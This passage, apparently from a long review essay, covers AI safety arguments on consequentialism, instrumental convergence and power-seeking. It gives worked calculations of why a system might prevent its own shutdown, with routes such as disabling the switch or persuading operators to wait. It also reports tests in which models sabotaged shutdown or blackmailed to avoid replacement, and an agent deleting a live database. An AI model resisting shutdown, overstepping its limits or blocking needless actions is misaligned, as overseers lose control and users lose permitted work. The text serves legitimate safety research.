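Scientist AI could help human researchers and act as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and a fixed rule would block the action if the estimate was too high. Separating the agent from the system that judges safety is attractive because the second system has no goal that the action would serve.

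Bengio and colleagues want the data and the laws of probability to determine a predictor's answers, so that it can't choose an answer for its effects. But if nervous depositors will read the reply, "will the bank fail?" has two accurate answers, because "yes" would cause a run on the bank and "no" would prevent one. Someone has to make the question precise, perhaps by asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

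Hudson's problem with untried plans also applies to the guardrail. Suppose it blocks any action that it estimates has more than a 1% chance of causing harm, and an action's true chance is 0.5%. If the guardrail estimates this correctly, the action goes ahead and the guardrail has a small expected error. If it estimates 2%, it blocks the action and nobody finds out that the estimate was wrong. Rewarding the guardrail for low error on the actions it allows would therefore teach it to block nearly everything. Scientist AI isn't meant to learn this way, but its developers would still have to keep that kind of feedback out when they updated it on experience from real use.

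A non-agentic design also doesn't stop people from building an agent around it. Someone could ask Scientist AI which of a thousand actions is most likely to achieve a goal and write a short program that carries out the answer, as in the loop that picks from five commands. If Gwern's argument is right, competitors would have reasons to do so. Restricting who can use the system, and for what, would reduce this risk, but its owners would have to enforce those restrictions because the design doesn't.

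Arbital questions whether the design can be free of planning. A sufficiently capable system may have to choose which thoughts to pursue by what they are likely to lead to. A scientific system that proposes experiments would also need to compare them by how much each is expected to reveal. That is planning over a narrow outcome, the system's own future uncertainty, and much of it could be harmless. But an experiment can change the world as well as measure it, and a system that ranked experiments only by what they revealed would ignore the damage they did.

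## Judging whether greater capability makes a system more consequentialist

Arbital's doubt about Scientist AI was that a capable enough system may have to plan, whatever its designers intend. Three arguments support some version of this, but each uses "more consequentialist" in a different sense. According to the coherence argument, a capable system's choices will fit a utility function. According to the selection argument, training for results produces systems that reason from ends to means. According to the internal competition argument, a system with mixed preferences will end up with preferences only about long-run results. A system can be consequentialist in one of these senses and not in another. For example, a chess program reasons from ends to means but has no preferences about anything after the game.

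### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose a booking program compares ferries on speed, comfort and reliability, and prefers whichever ferry is better on two of the three. Here is how the ferries rank, with 1 as the best:

| Ferry | Speed | Comfort | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Noon | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Evening | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The program prefers morning to noon, noon to evening, and evening to morning. Suppose it holds a noon ticket and £10, and will pay £1 each time to change to a ferry it prefers. It changes from noon to morning, then to evening, then back to noon. It now has its original ticket and £7. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

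No utility function fits these preferences. If *u* is the value of each ticket in pounds, the three changes require

$$u(\text{morning})-u(\text{noon})>1,\quad u(\text{evening})-u(\text{morning})>1,\quad u(\text{noon})-u(\text{evening})>1.$$

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 3, so the three can't all be true.

This pump only works on a program that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the program knows all three offers in advance, and knows that they stop once it refuses one. It can work out that if it accepts the second, it will also accept the third and end up with the noon ticket. It prefers the morning ticket, so it pays £1 for that and refuses the second offer. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson built more careful pumps for agents that know every offer in advance.

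### From money pumps to expected utility

The usual coherence argument combines money pumps with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four assumptions:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: an agent that likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, likes *A* at least as much as *C*.
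3. Independence: the rule that Hammond derived from his conditions on decision trees, which lets the agent ignore whatever two gambles have in common.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, then some gamble between *A* and *C* is good enough to beat *B*, and another is bad enough to lose to it.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that, for any lotteries *p* and *q*,

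$$p\succsim q\iff\sum_x p(x)\,u(x)\ge\sum_x q(x)\,u(x),$$

where ≿ means "the agent likes at least as much as".

The coherence argument adds two claims to the theorem. The first is that an agent violating any of the four assumptions is vulnerable to a money pump, and the second is that a sufficiently advanced AI won't be. If both are true, such an AI will act as though it maximised expected utility. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales both reject the argument, but they dispute different parts of it.

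#### Thornley on incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the results that AI safety writers had cited for the claim that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy it considers worse than an available alternative. He found that none of them established it. Savage's theorem is a representation theorem and does not address exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

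Thornley's main objection is to completeness. Imagine someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they may well still have no preference, in which case they have what he calls a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps, so an agent that has one can't be an expected utility maximiser.

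In the standard money pump for gaps, the agent starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, which it may do because it doesn't prefer the egg. It then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, which it may also do, and ends up a dollar worse off. But its preferences required neither swap, and it can protect itself with a policy of never choosing something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. An agent could therefore become very good at avoiding losses and still keep its gaps. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's pumps for the other three assumptions assume completeness.

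A critic in the discussion of the essay objected that one could equally say there are no voting impossibility theorems, because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem aren't universally true either. Thornley replied that he had used earlier writers' own definition of a coherence theorem, and that no theorem meets it. He seems right about the literature, and the critic is right that a theorem with assumptions is still a theorem. For forecasting, it matters whether capable systems will satisfy completeness, and we can't learn that from the theorem or its name.

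John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) assumes a world in which every action has one certain result and the agent's values concern only the state at some final time. These restrictions are severe, but the second lets the theorem rule out some behavior, because the agent's actions can't be explained by a preference for the steps along the way.

#### Bales on whether avoiding exploitation is worth it

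Money pumps are supposed to show that an AI would lose something by violating the assumptions. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds that they don't show this for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10%, 1% or 0.001% chance of some terrible outcome. The agent gets something for its penny each time, though its behavior may look strange. Bales thinks an AI might reasonably behave like this if it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people.

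He is more sympathetic than Thornley to the money-pump argument for completeness. He suspects it succeeds when the aim is to model what an AI will do rather than how it decides, but he doesn't develop the point.

His more general objection is that full immunity to money pumps may not be worth the effort. Company boards compete ruthlessly, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences just as the ferry program's two-out-of-three rule does. Someone can pump money from an agent with circular preferences only if they know about those preferences, want to exploit them and control the right goods. A fraudster, or a trader who understands the stock market better, can take money even from an agent without circular preferences, so developers might protect their system more by teaching it finance than by making it fully immune to money pumps.

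Immunity also requires computation, because choosing by expected utility is intractable when the agent distinguishes very many states of the world. A system that designs its own successor may also have reason not to remove its circular preferences. Suppose the booking program builds a replacement that prefers morning to noon, noon to evening, and morning to evening. The replacement will pay £1 to change an evening ticket for a morning one. The original prefers the evening ticket, so by its standards the replacement has paid £1 for a worse ticket.

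Finally, Bales makes Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, so we can't predict anything from the theory until we know something about an AI's utility function. The argument still supports the claim that pressure to avoid losses will push a capable system towards consistent trade-offs, mostly in situations it meets often or in which somebody is likely to exploit it. AI Impacts had already defended a claim of about this strength against Shah, describing the pressure as a force towards goal-directed behaviour.

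This kind of pressure is plausible, but it pushes a system towards consistency. Making the ferry program's preferences consistent would stop it from wasting money on ticket changes. It would not extend the program's plans beyond ferries or make it forecast anything it didn't forecast before.

### Training for results

Yudkowsky made a version of the selection argument, which concerns how capable systems produce their results, in conversations with Ngo and Shah in late 2021. In Shah's summary, which Yudkowsky corrected in places, plans with a large effect on the world require forecasting what will happen, noticing obstacles and searching for ways round them, because a long list of shallow rules goes wrong too soon. Developers select for systems that do impressive things, so if they continue, they will eventually select for general means-end reasoning. This selection has little effect on which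 ends the system reasons about.

Counting gives some idea of why rules might run out. Take a town with 30 roads, any of which may be closed. There are

$$2^{30}\approx 1.07\text{ billion}$$

patterns of closures, and a table of directions needs an entry for each. A planner needs a map of the 30 roads and a way to compare routes. A training process that rewards arrivals, under enough different patterns, will have trouble producing the table.

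A network could also learn rules such as "if the bridge is shut, head for the tunnel", which cover millions of patterns at once without comparing routes. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't settle whether the network plans, since an agent can contain a world model without using it to search.

#### Ngo's doubts

Ngo agreed that a large amount of consequentialism would be very dangerous, but he doubted that Yudkowsky's concept was precise enough to support predictions. He compared it to George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which an enthusiast can apply to almost anything in hindsight, and asked for cases where the concept had predicted something new. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He saw consequentialism as more like probability theory or calculus than like Newton's theory of gravity, and thought the useful question was how we know that a particular system comes close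 to the abstraction.

One exchange shows what worried Ngo. He pointed out that people often don't treat their concepts as a means of reaching a destination, and gave the instinct not to kill as an example. Yudkowsky replied that people still have a consequentialist structure but lack insight into it. He may be right about people, but it's hard to see what would count against the theory if agents that consult consequences confirm it and agents that don't are said to lack self-knowledge. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the kind of test that separates goals from habits in rats, such as checking whether the behaviour changes when its results do.

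Ngo also pointed to Yudkowsky's earlier argument that an AI able to improve itself would rapidly become far more capable. That argument might still be correct, but AI then made great progress in a way it hadn't covered, as developers trained networks on thousands of chips. Ngo inferred that further surprises could make means-end reasoning matter less, or later, than the abstract argument suggests. Yudkowsky replied that his argument had been correct but about the wrong subject. He agreed that another surprise was quite possible, but he saw no reason to expect one that happened to make AI safer.

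#### Shah's doubts

Shah accepted more of the argument, agreeing that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that developers will build systems that produce such plans. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky partly because he thought the reasoning might well end up aimed at a good enough goal without much special effort.

Shah also expected rules to become gradually less shallow until they amount to planning. He read Yudkowsky as expecting a sharper break between systems made of many rules and systems that plan. This may be the most important of the three disagreements for evaluators. If Shah is right, they should see partial planning in weaker systems and be able to follow its growth. If the break is sharp, tests on current models could be a poor guide to models released a year later.

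#### Which kind of training does the selecting

Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, makes the argument depend on where a system's abilities come from. He illustrates this with partly invented chances that a language model will produce the right proof of a hard theorem:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | $10^{-50}$ |
| After pre-training on text | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI ratings | 1% |
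| After training on checked answers | 30% |

In this example, pre-training multiplies the chance by $10^{47}$, and everything afterwards multiplies it by 300. Byrnes therefore thinks that when such a model does something skilful, it is nearly always because a person would have done the same in similar circumstances. The model imitates human kindness as well as competence, and when people act kindly, it isn't usually the first step in a scheme.

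Training on checked answers reinforces any method that passes the checks. Byrnes expects more training of this kind to make models more ruthless, and cites users' reports that recent reasoning models lie and cheat more than the previous generation. He concedes that some of this came from faulty training environments in which cheating worked, which developers can fix. The reports are weak evidence that the models are more consequentialist, because a model that learned to cheat on tests may be cheating out of habit rather than planning.

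Byrnes worries mainly about a future kind of AI that learns nearly everything from reward, as he thinks people do, and has no imitated behaviour to fall back on. Anyone applying the selection argument to a particular system therefore needs to know how much of its skill came from imitation. For language models, that share is changing as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

### Whether long-run preferences win

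Suppose training has produced something like Byrnes's paperclip maximiser, which wants there to be many paperclips by 2100 and wants people to remain in control throughout. Will its preference for human control last?

Byrnes considers three reasons to think that AI systems will end up with pure preferences about the future, and doubts them all to some degree. One is that systems with such preferences will outcompete the rest. He thinks a system that also has other preferences could be consequentialist enough to win. John von Neumann wasn't a pure consequentialist, but Byrnes thinks an AI equivalent to a million sped-up copies of him could prevent any rival from appearing.

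Another reason is that training favours whatever gets the most reward, and in the limit a system that explicitly pursues reward gets the most. Byrnes takes this argument seriously for the usual kind of reinforcement learning, because a reward based on visible behaviour is the same whether the system learns "don't do bad things" or "don't get caught". He suspects the human brain uses another kind of reward, which produces real compassion, and hopes researchers can work out how to copy it.

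The remaining reason is that a system's preferences compete, and those about the long run override the rest as the system reflects on them. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or overstated. People who believe it sometimes talk about "optimisation pressure" as if it came from outside the system, whereas he thinks an AI's own preferences determine what it optimises and which methods it uses. They also tend to imagine every other preference as a rule that the system follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes. But someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend doesn't look for loopholes, and may apply all their intelligence to being one.

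#### What a system would pass on

One of Byrnes's critics offered a better version of the argument, based on successors. An AI that wants there to be more human lives has a reason to build a successor that wants the same, but an AI that objects only to committing murder *itself* does not, because the successor's murders wouldn't be its own. The critic compared the second AI to someone disgusted by picking up insects, who may not want to lose that disgust but may still be happy to hire a person who doesn't share it.

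Byrnes replied that many preferences are neither about the distant future nor tied to one agent. One example is "People should stay in control throughout", and a system that held this preference would want its successor to hold it too. He added that the human sense of responsibility already covers some of the other cases. For example, a man who builds a robot to murder his friend has been a bad friend, even though the robot did the killing. The critic largely agreed.

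According to Bales, a system that judges its successor by its own current preferences will want to pass on even the circular ones, provided it cares about the outcomes no matter who brings them about. So internal competition seems to threaten mainly preferences about the system's own conduct. Developers who train an assistant never to deceive anyone should ask whether it also objects to deception by the programs it writes.

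#### Switching between goals

Another critic objected that Byrnes hadn't specified how a mixed system trades one preference off against another. If the system switches between two utility functions depending on the situation, whichever is active gives it a reason to abolish the other.

Suppose a route service minimises driving time on weekdays and maximises scenery at weekends. On Friday, it predicts that it will choose a 60-minute scenic road over a 40-minute one on Saturday. It can edit its settings so that it chooses the faster road, but doing so would delay Friday's trip by 5 minutes. The edit would still save 15 minutes overall, so by Friday's standard the service should make it.

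The service has a reason to edit itself only if its weekday goal also covers Saturday's driving. If Friday's goal covers only Friday's trip, the edit takes 5 minutes and gains nothing. The service also has no reason to edit itself if it always applies one score that combines time and scenery. Internal conflict therefore requires at least one preference that extends beyond the situations in which it controls behavior, and the system must be able to act on that preference. The argument is partly right, because a preference about the year 2100 does extend far. Whether other preferences give way to it depends on how developers or training combined them.

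### Capability without long-range goals

#### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that AI could become more capable without becoming a single agent with ever wider goals. He described an economy of AI services, each with a limited task to finish with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones. Together, they could do as much as a single general agent.

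To build a bridge this way, an engineer might have one service draft designs, another simulate storms and a third estimate costs. The drafting service could be better than any human designer and compare thousands of girders by their predicted strength. It would be a consequentialist agent only in how it chooses girders. Making it more capable would improve its girder designs but wouldn't lead it to plan for next year's contracts.

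This picture weakens the selection argument because it changes what developers select for. If they reward each service for its own short task, selection doesn't favour plans that extend beyond that task. Yudkowsky doubted that systems made of shallow rules could do research at the level he thought necessary, but a bounded service may still search deeply within its task. The harder problem is that owners gain time and money by letting a system manage the whole project, as Gwern argued about tools. Here, that would mean connecting the services in a loop.

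*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly argues, in reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that we don't need to build AI with long-term consequentialist motivations that would remain good under extreme optimisation, especially at the intermediate levels of capability where AI could first help with safety research. As with Drexler's services, this supports a choice that developers could make, but it isn't a prediction that they will.

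#### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed the prediction itself in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The pessimists he is answering argue that a model trained to reach many different goals will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will then seek power in general. Amodei objects that this assumes a model pursues one narrow goal in "a clean, consequentialist manner". He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much messier and take on a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from the text they learn from. In his account, later training mostly selects among these, and it can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so that the model doesn't have to work out its means from its ends.

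He doesn't conclude that capable models will be safe. He expects their coherence over long tasks to grow with their capability, and some fraction of their strange behaviours to be both persistent and destructive. A model might even seek power because it had absorbed the personality of a villain in a novel, with no calculation that power would be useful. (Amodei's company sells such models, and much of the research he relies on is its own.)

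Readers on LessWrong argued about whether this answers the pessimists. One objected that power is useful because of how the world works, as seen in markets, biology and war, and that the personality of today's models doesn't change this. The same reader argued that if someone builds a capable system that doesn't seek power, somebody else can build a stronger one that does, probably with less effort.

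Another reader defended Amodei by imagining two programming agents. One searches for the actions that would maximise the probability that the software gets written, and finds that taking over the world is among them. The other has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It can follow the argument for taking over the world, and may find nothing wrong with it, but it keeps writing code because its training didn't shape it to act on such arguments. This reader called the second way of working "shaped cognition" and thought that language models mostly worked this way.

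People seem to act both from habit and by reasoning from consequences. Landing on the Moon, for example, could not have been done by habit. But studies of expertise find that in established fields it is often novices who reason from consequences, while experts see the right move at once. The critic was unconvinced by examples of people reasoning badly and recommended looking at highly competitive settings where unusual success is possible. Amodei's defender conceded that the case for shaped cognition was too weak to justify building a very powerful AI.

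The critic's point about stronger rivals concerns what people could build, while Amodei's concerns what current methods tend to produce, so both could be true. Tests can address their disagreement about what a shaped system does when its usual methods fail. Suppose a programming agent lacks permission to install a library it needs. Reporting the problem or trying the workarounds programmers usually try would look like shaped behavior. Finding a route that no programmer in its training data would have taken, because the route gets the software finished, would look more like a search over outcomes.

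### What measurements show so far

#### Choices between described outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the coherence of language models' preferences. They asked models which outcome they preferred in many pairs of described outcomes, then fitted a single number, a utility, to each outcome. These utilities predicted the choices of larger, more capable models better than those of smaller ones, and the more capable models had fewer circular preferences.

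Almost any set of answers would show some consistency. If a model compared three options in pairs and decided each comparison by coin toss, two of the eight possible results would be cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), so its answers would look transitive three times in four. A cycle rate well below one in four therefore shows that the answers have some order.

The bigger weakness is that the models had to choose. Suppose a model picks the egg half the time and the album half the time. The fitted utilities will be equal, which treats the model as indifferent, but it may instead have one of Thornley's gaps or just tend to pick whichever option comes first. Offering the egg plus a dollar against the album would help to separate these explanations. An indifferent model should now nearly always take the egg and the dollar, while a model with a gap might keep splitting its choices. Without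 such checks, the method assumes completeness, which Thornley thinks capable agents could do without.

The result is evidence for the coherence argument's conclusion, at least for stated preferences. It's weaker evidence for the argument's reasoning, since nobody was running money pumps on these models during training. The models could have become more consistent by learning to imitate people whose rankings largely agree. The result also doesn't show that a model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks higher in a questionnaire.

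#### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Bales asked whether more intelligence might make an agent *easier* to exploit. He cited an observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms of expected utility than people do. A more intelligent agent makes finer distinctions, so its preferences can conflict in more places. He also cited a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

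*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests a related idea by running a model many times on the same task and dividing its errors into two parts. For a numerical answer *X* and a true value *t*, the division is

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-t)^2]=\underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[X]-t)^2}_{\text{consistent}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(X)}_{\text{inconsistent}}.$$

The paper defines incoherence as the inconsistent part's share of the total. Suppose a drive really takes 40 minutes and three services forecast it repeatedly:

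| Forecasts | Consistent error | Inconsistent error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 or 50, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 40 or 60, equally often | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should make consistent errors, like the service that always returns 50. In the experiments, the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of scale varied, but in several settings the larger, more capable models were more incoherent.

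This counts against a simple version of the selection argument, in which better models fail more and more like determined planners with the wrong goal, and it supports Amodei's description of models as messy. But incoherence is the share of error that is inconsistent, so it can rise while a system becomes more reliable. If a small model has a consistent error of 90 and an inconsistent error of 10, and a large one has 5 of each, incoherence rises from 10% to 50% although both kinds of error have fallen. If these models plan at all, the large one plans better.

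The measure also doesn't identify goals. A service that always says 50 may have the wrong distance stored for one road, and no goal. A mouse that wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell will end up in different places on different days. To connect the errors with planning, an experimenter would need to check whether the consistent errors all favour one outcome, and whether they change when that outcome is no longer available.

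Longer tasks provide some evidence in the other direction. Amodei cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, could complete tasks that take a human about four hours, with a 50% success rate. A system can't do that unless its efforts stay coherent throughout the task. This supports the part of the selection argument that predicts systems will pursue assigned tasks more persistently, whether they do so by searching over outcomes or through well-trained working habits.

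None of these measurements tests whether preferences compete within a system. A test would need a system with both kinds of preference and some influence over its successor. For example, experimenters could give a system a preference about its own honesty and a preference for honesty in general, let it write the training instructions for its successor, and compare which preference survives in models trained on those instructions. If the critic's argument about successors is right, the preference about the system's own honesty should disappear first.

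## What planning over effects leads a system to do, and how to limit it

Suppose an AI system values a finished task at 1 and an unfinished one at 0. There is a 0.3 probability that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. The system can prevent this, at a cost of 0.05 in time and effort. If it values only the result, it compares

$$\text{leave the switch alone: } 0.7\times 1=0.70$$

$$\text{prevent shutdown: } 1-0.05=0.95$$

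and prevents the shutdown. The calculation involves no fear of death, and it would come out the same if the task were curing a disease or making paperclips. In general, a system that values the finished task at *V* and faces a probability *p* of shutdown will pay any cost *c* for which

$$c<pV.$$

Here it would pay up to 0.30.

The system also has to know about the switch and have some way to interfere with it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. People can switch MuZero off whenever they like, because it almost certainly doesn't know they can and has no means of stopping them.

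### Goals that help with almost any task

Staying switched on is an instrumental goal for this system. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning they help with a very wide range of final goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, resources, information, better reasoning and keeping options open.

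The same calculation applies to each of these. If a second computer would raise the chance of finishing from 0.70 to 0.80, it is worth up to 0.10 to the system. If the operators plan to give the system a different goal before it finishes, the system has the same reason to stop them as it has to prevent a shutdown, because either would leave the present task undone.

Bostrom inferred that because these goals are useful to so many intelligent agents, many of them will probably pursue the goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this inference needs more support. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, if our system had to do something it disvalued at 0.5 to prevent shutdown, it would leave the switch alone,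 because that would be worth 0.70 and preventing shutdown only 0.45.

Thorstad adds that arguments for an AI catastrophe need the much stronger premise that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A system that gives up 0.05 to keep running may be unwilling to go anywhere near that far. He is right that the usefulness of power doesn't establish this premise. But his bank example works because he has other values that count against robbing the bank, and a system that values only the result has no such values.

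### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced "a wide range of goals" with something they could count. Suppose a system can end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. If each state is equally likely to be the best one for the system's goal, avoiding shutdown is best for three goals in four.

The theorem doesn't require anyone to know how likely each goal is. Four different rewards, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and 18 of those put the highest reward on a state other than shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many of the redistributed versions favour the larger set of end states as favour the smaller one. They use "most goals" in this sense.

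They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions *R*:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the greatest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ, which is less than 1, determines how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has power 1/2. A state from which it can go straight to any of *n* places and stay there has power *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 2/3 for two places.

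The result about shutdown has several conditions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can see which state it is in.
2. The agent follows an optimal policy for its reward.
3. It maximises its average reward over unlimited time.
4. Nothing else is reachable after shutdown, and at least two other places to stay are reachable without it.

In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

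Condition 3 removes the cost of prevention, because a single payment of 0.05 has no effect on an average over unlimited time. We can put the cost back for the system at the start of this section. Give each of the four end states a random value between 0 and 1. The system should pay if the best of the other three beats shutdown by more than *d* = 0.05/0.3 = 1/6, which has probability

$$(1-d)-\frac{1-d^4}{4}\approx 0.58.$$

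So 58% of these random goals favour paying to prevent shutdown, instead of 75%.

#### Whether counting goals predicts anything

Thorstad has a good objection to the counting. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large, harmless place, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, that an agent can never leave but can move around in freely. In our example, Dreamland has nine states and there are three ordinary ones, so nine goals in twelve now favour Dreamland. If real agents would go there, the danger is easy to fix. If they would instead see that the nine states are much the same and treat them as one, then counting states was already a poor guide to their behaviour.

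He also objects that an agent acts on the goal it has, and the redistributed versions of that goal don't affect what it does. They would help us predict its behaviour only if we could use them to work out which goals training is likely to produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

Later work tries to address trained systems more directly. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramár argued in 2023 that an agent which learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But *The Veto Variable* also notes Turner's warning that trained policies don't generally optimise the reward they were trained on, so results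 about optimal policies may not apply to them.

Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim about power. If one door leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and another to a choice between C and D, neither gives more power, so knowing that an agent seeks power doesn't tell us which it will choose. A third door that leads to a choice among all four is at least as good as either, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a real chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

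Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. One reason for doubt, which Thorstad cites from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, is that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with. The theorem supports a modest expectation that a capable planner with an unknown goal will often have a reason to avoid shutdown. The strength of that reason and the planner's other goals depend on the particular system.

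### Why blocking one route tends to produce another

Developers who find a system interfering with its off switch might forbid that action. Arbital warns that the system will then tend to choose the next-best way to get the same result, which is often very similar to the blocked action. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy.

| Option | Cost | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch | 0.05 | 0.95 |
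| Persuade the operators to wait | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Arrange for another program to finish the task | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 0.70 |

The system loses only 0.02 if the first option is blocked, and 0.05 if the first two are blocked. Leaving the switch alone becomes its best choice only when it would lose at least 0.30 with every workable alternative. The developers don't know all the alternatives, and a more capable system may find some with which it would lose less.

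Blocking an action works better when a system has few alternatives. A chess program can't get round a forbidden move by persuading its opponent to resign, because it models only the board. Blocking also works better when a system acts out of habit. If a system disables the switch because it has seen programmers do so, training it out of that one action may be enough, since it isn't looking for other ways to keep running.

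### What tests and incidents show

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave language models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. The highest rate of sabotage was 97%. Rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, including how clear the instruction to allow shutdown was and how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

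In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind responded to an early report of these experiments. They thought the models might have been trying to follow conflicting instructions, since the prompt asked them both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When they added to the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting.

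This is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in those three models. It doesn't settle whether they were planning. A planner would also stop resisting if the new instruction made it value obedience more than finished problems. To test for planning, an experimenter could keep the instructions the same and change what resistance achieves:

| Change to the situation | Leaves the switch | Prevents shutdown |
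|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Shutdown comes after the last problem | 1 | 0.95 |
| Another system will finish the problems | 1 | 0.95 |
| Prevention costs 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Shutdown has a probability of only 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A planner whose only goal is to finish the problems should resist only in the first row. If a model also resists when another system will finish the problems, it may have the goal of staying on, or it may be acting from habit, like the model that collected useless keys. Changing the cost and the probability would help distinguish these explanations, because a system that plans to stay on should respond to both.

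*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports that, in fictional company scenarios, models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Those statements may not reflect what the model believed, but the gap shows how hard it is to predict from tests how a model will behave outside them.

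Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about agents, because a model can answer such a question correctly and still behave badly in the middle of a task.

Agents have also caused harm in ordinary use. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's live database during a freeze on changes. Such harm is evidence of planning only if it served something the agent was trying to achieve, and a destructive mistake can leave similar records. According to *The Veto Variable*, published in September 2026, whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as a disadvantage is still an open empirical question.

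### Training for approval of each step

Scientist AI and question-answering systems are meant to avoid the calculation altogether by not choosing outputs for their effects. Other designs let a system pursue results but change how it compares its options. If they work, the system does not interfere with its off switch and finishes the task 70% of the time. The unfinished tasks are not a flaw, because operators who switch a system off presumably have a reason. The drawback to consider is anything else the design makes the system worse at.

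Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change what reinforcement learning rewards. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Where ordinary reinforcement learning also counts rewards that come many steps later, MONA scores each action *a* in situation *s* only by

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on.

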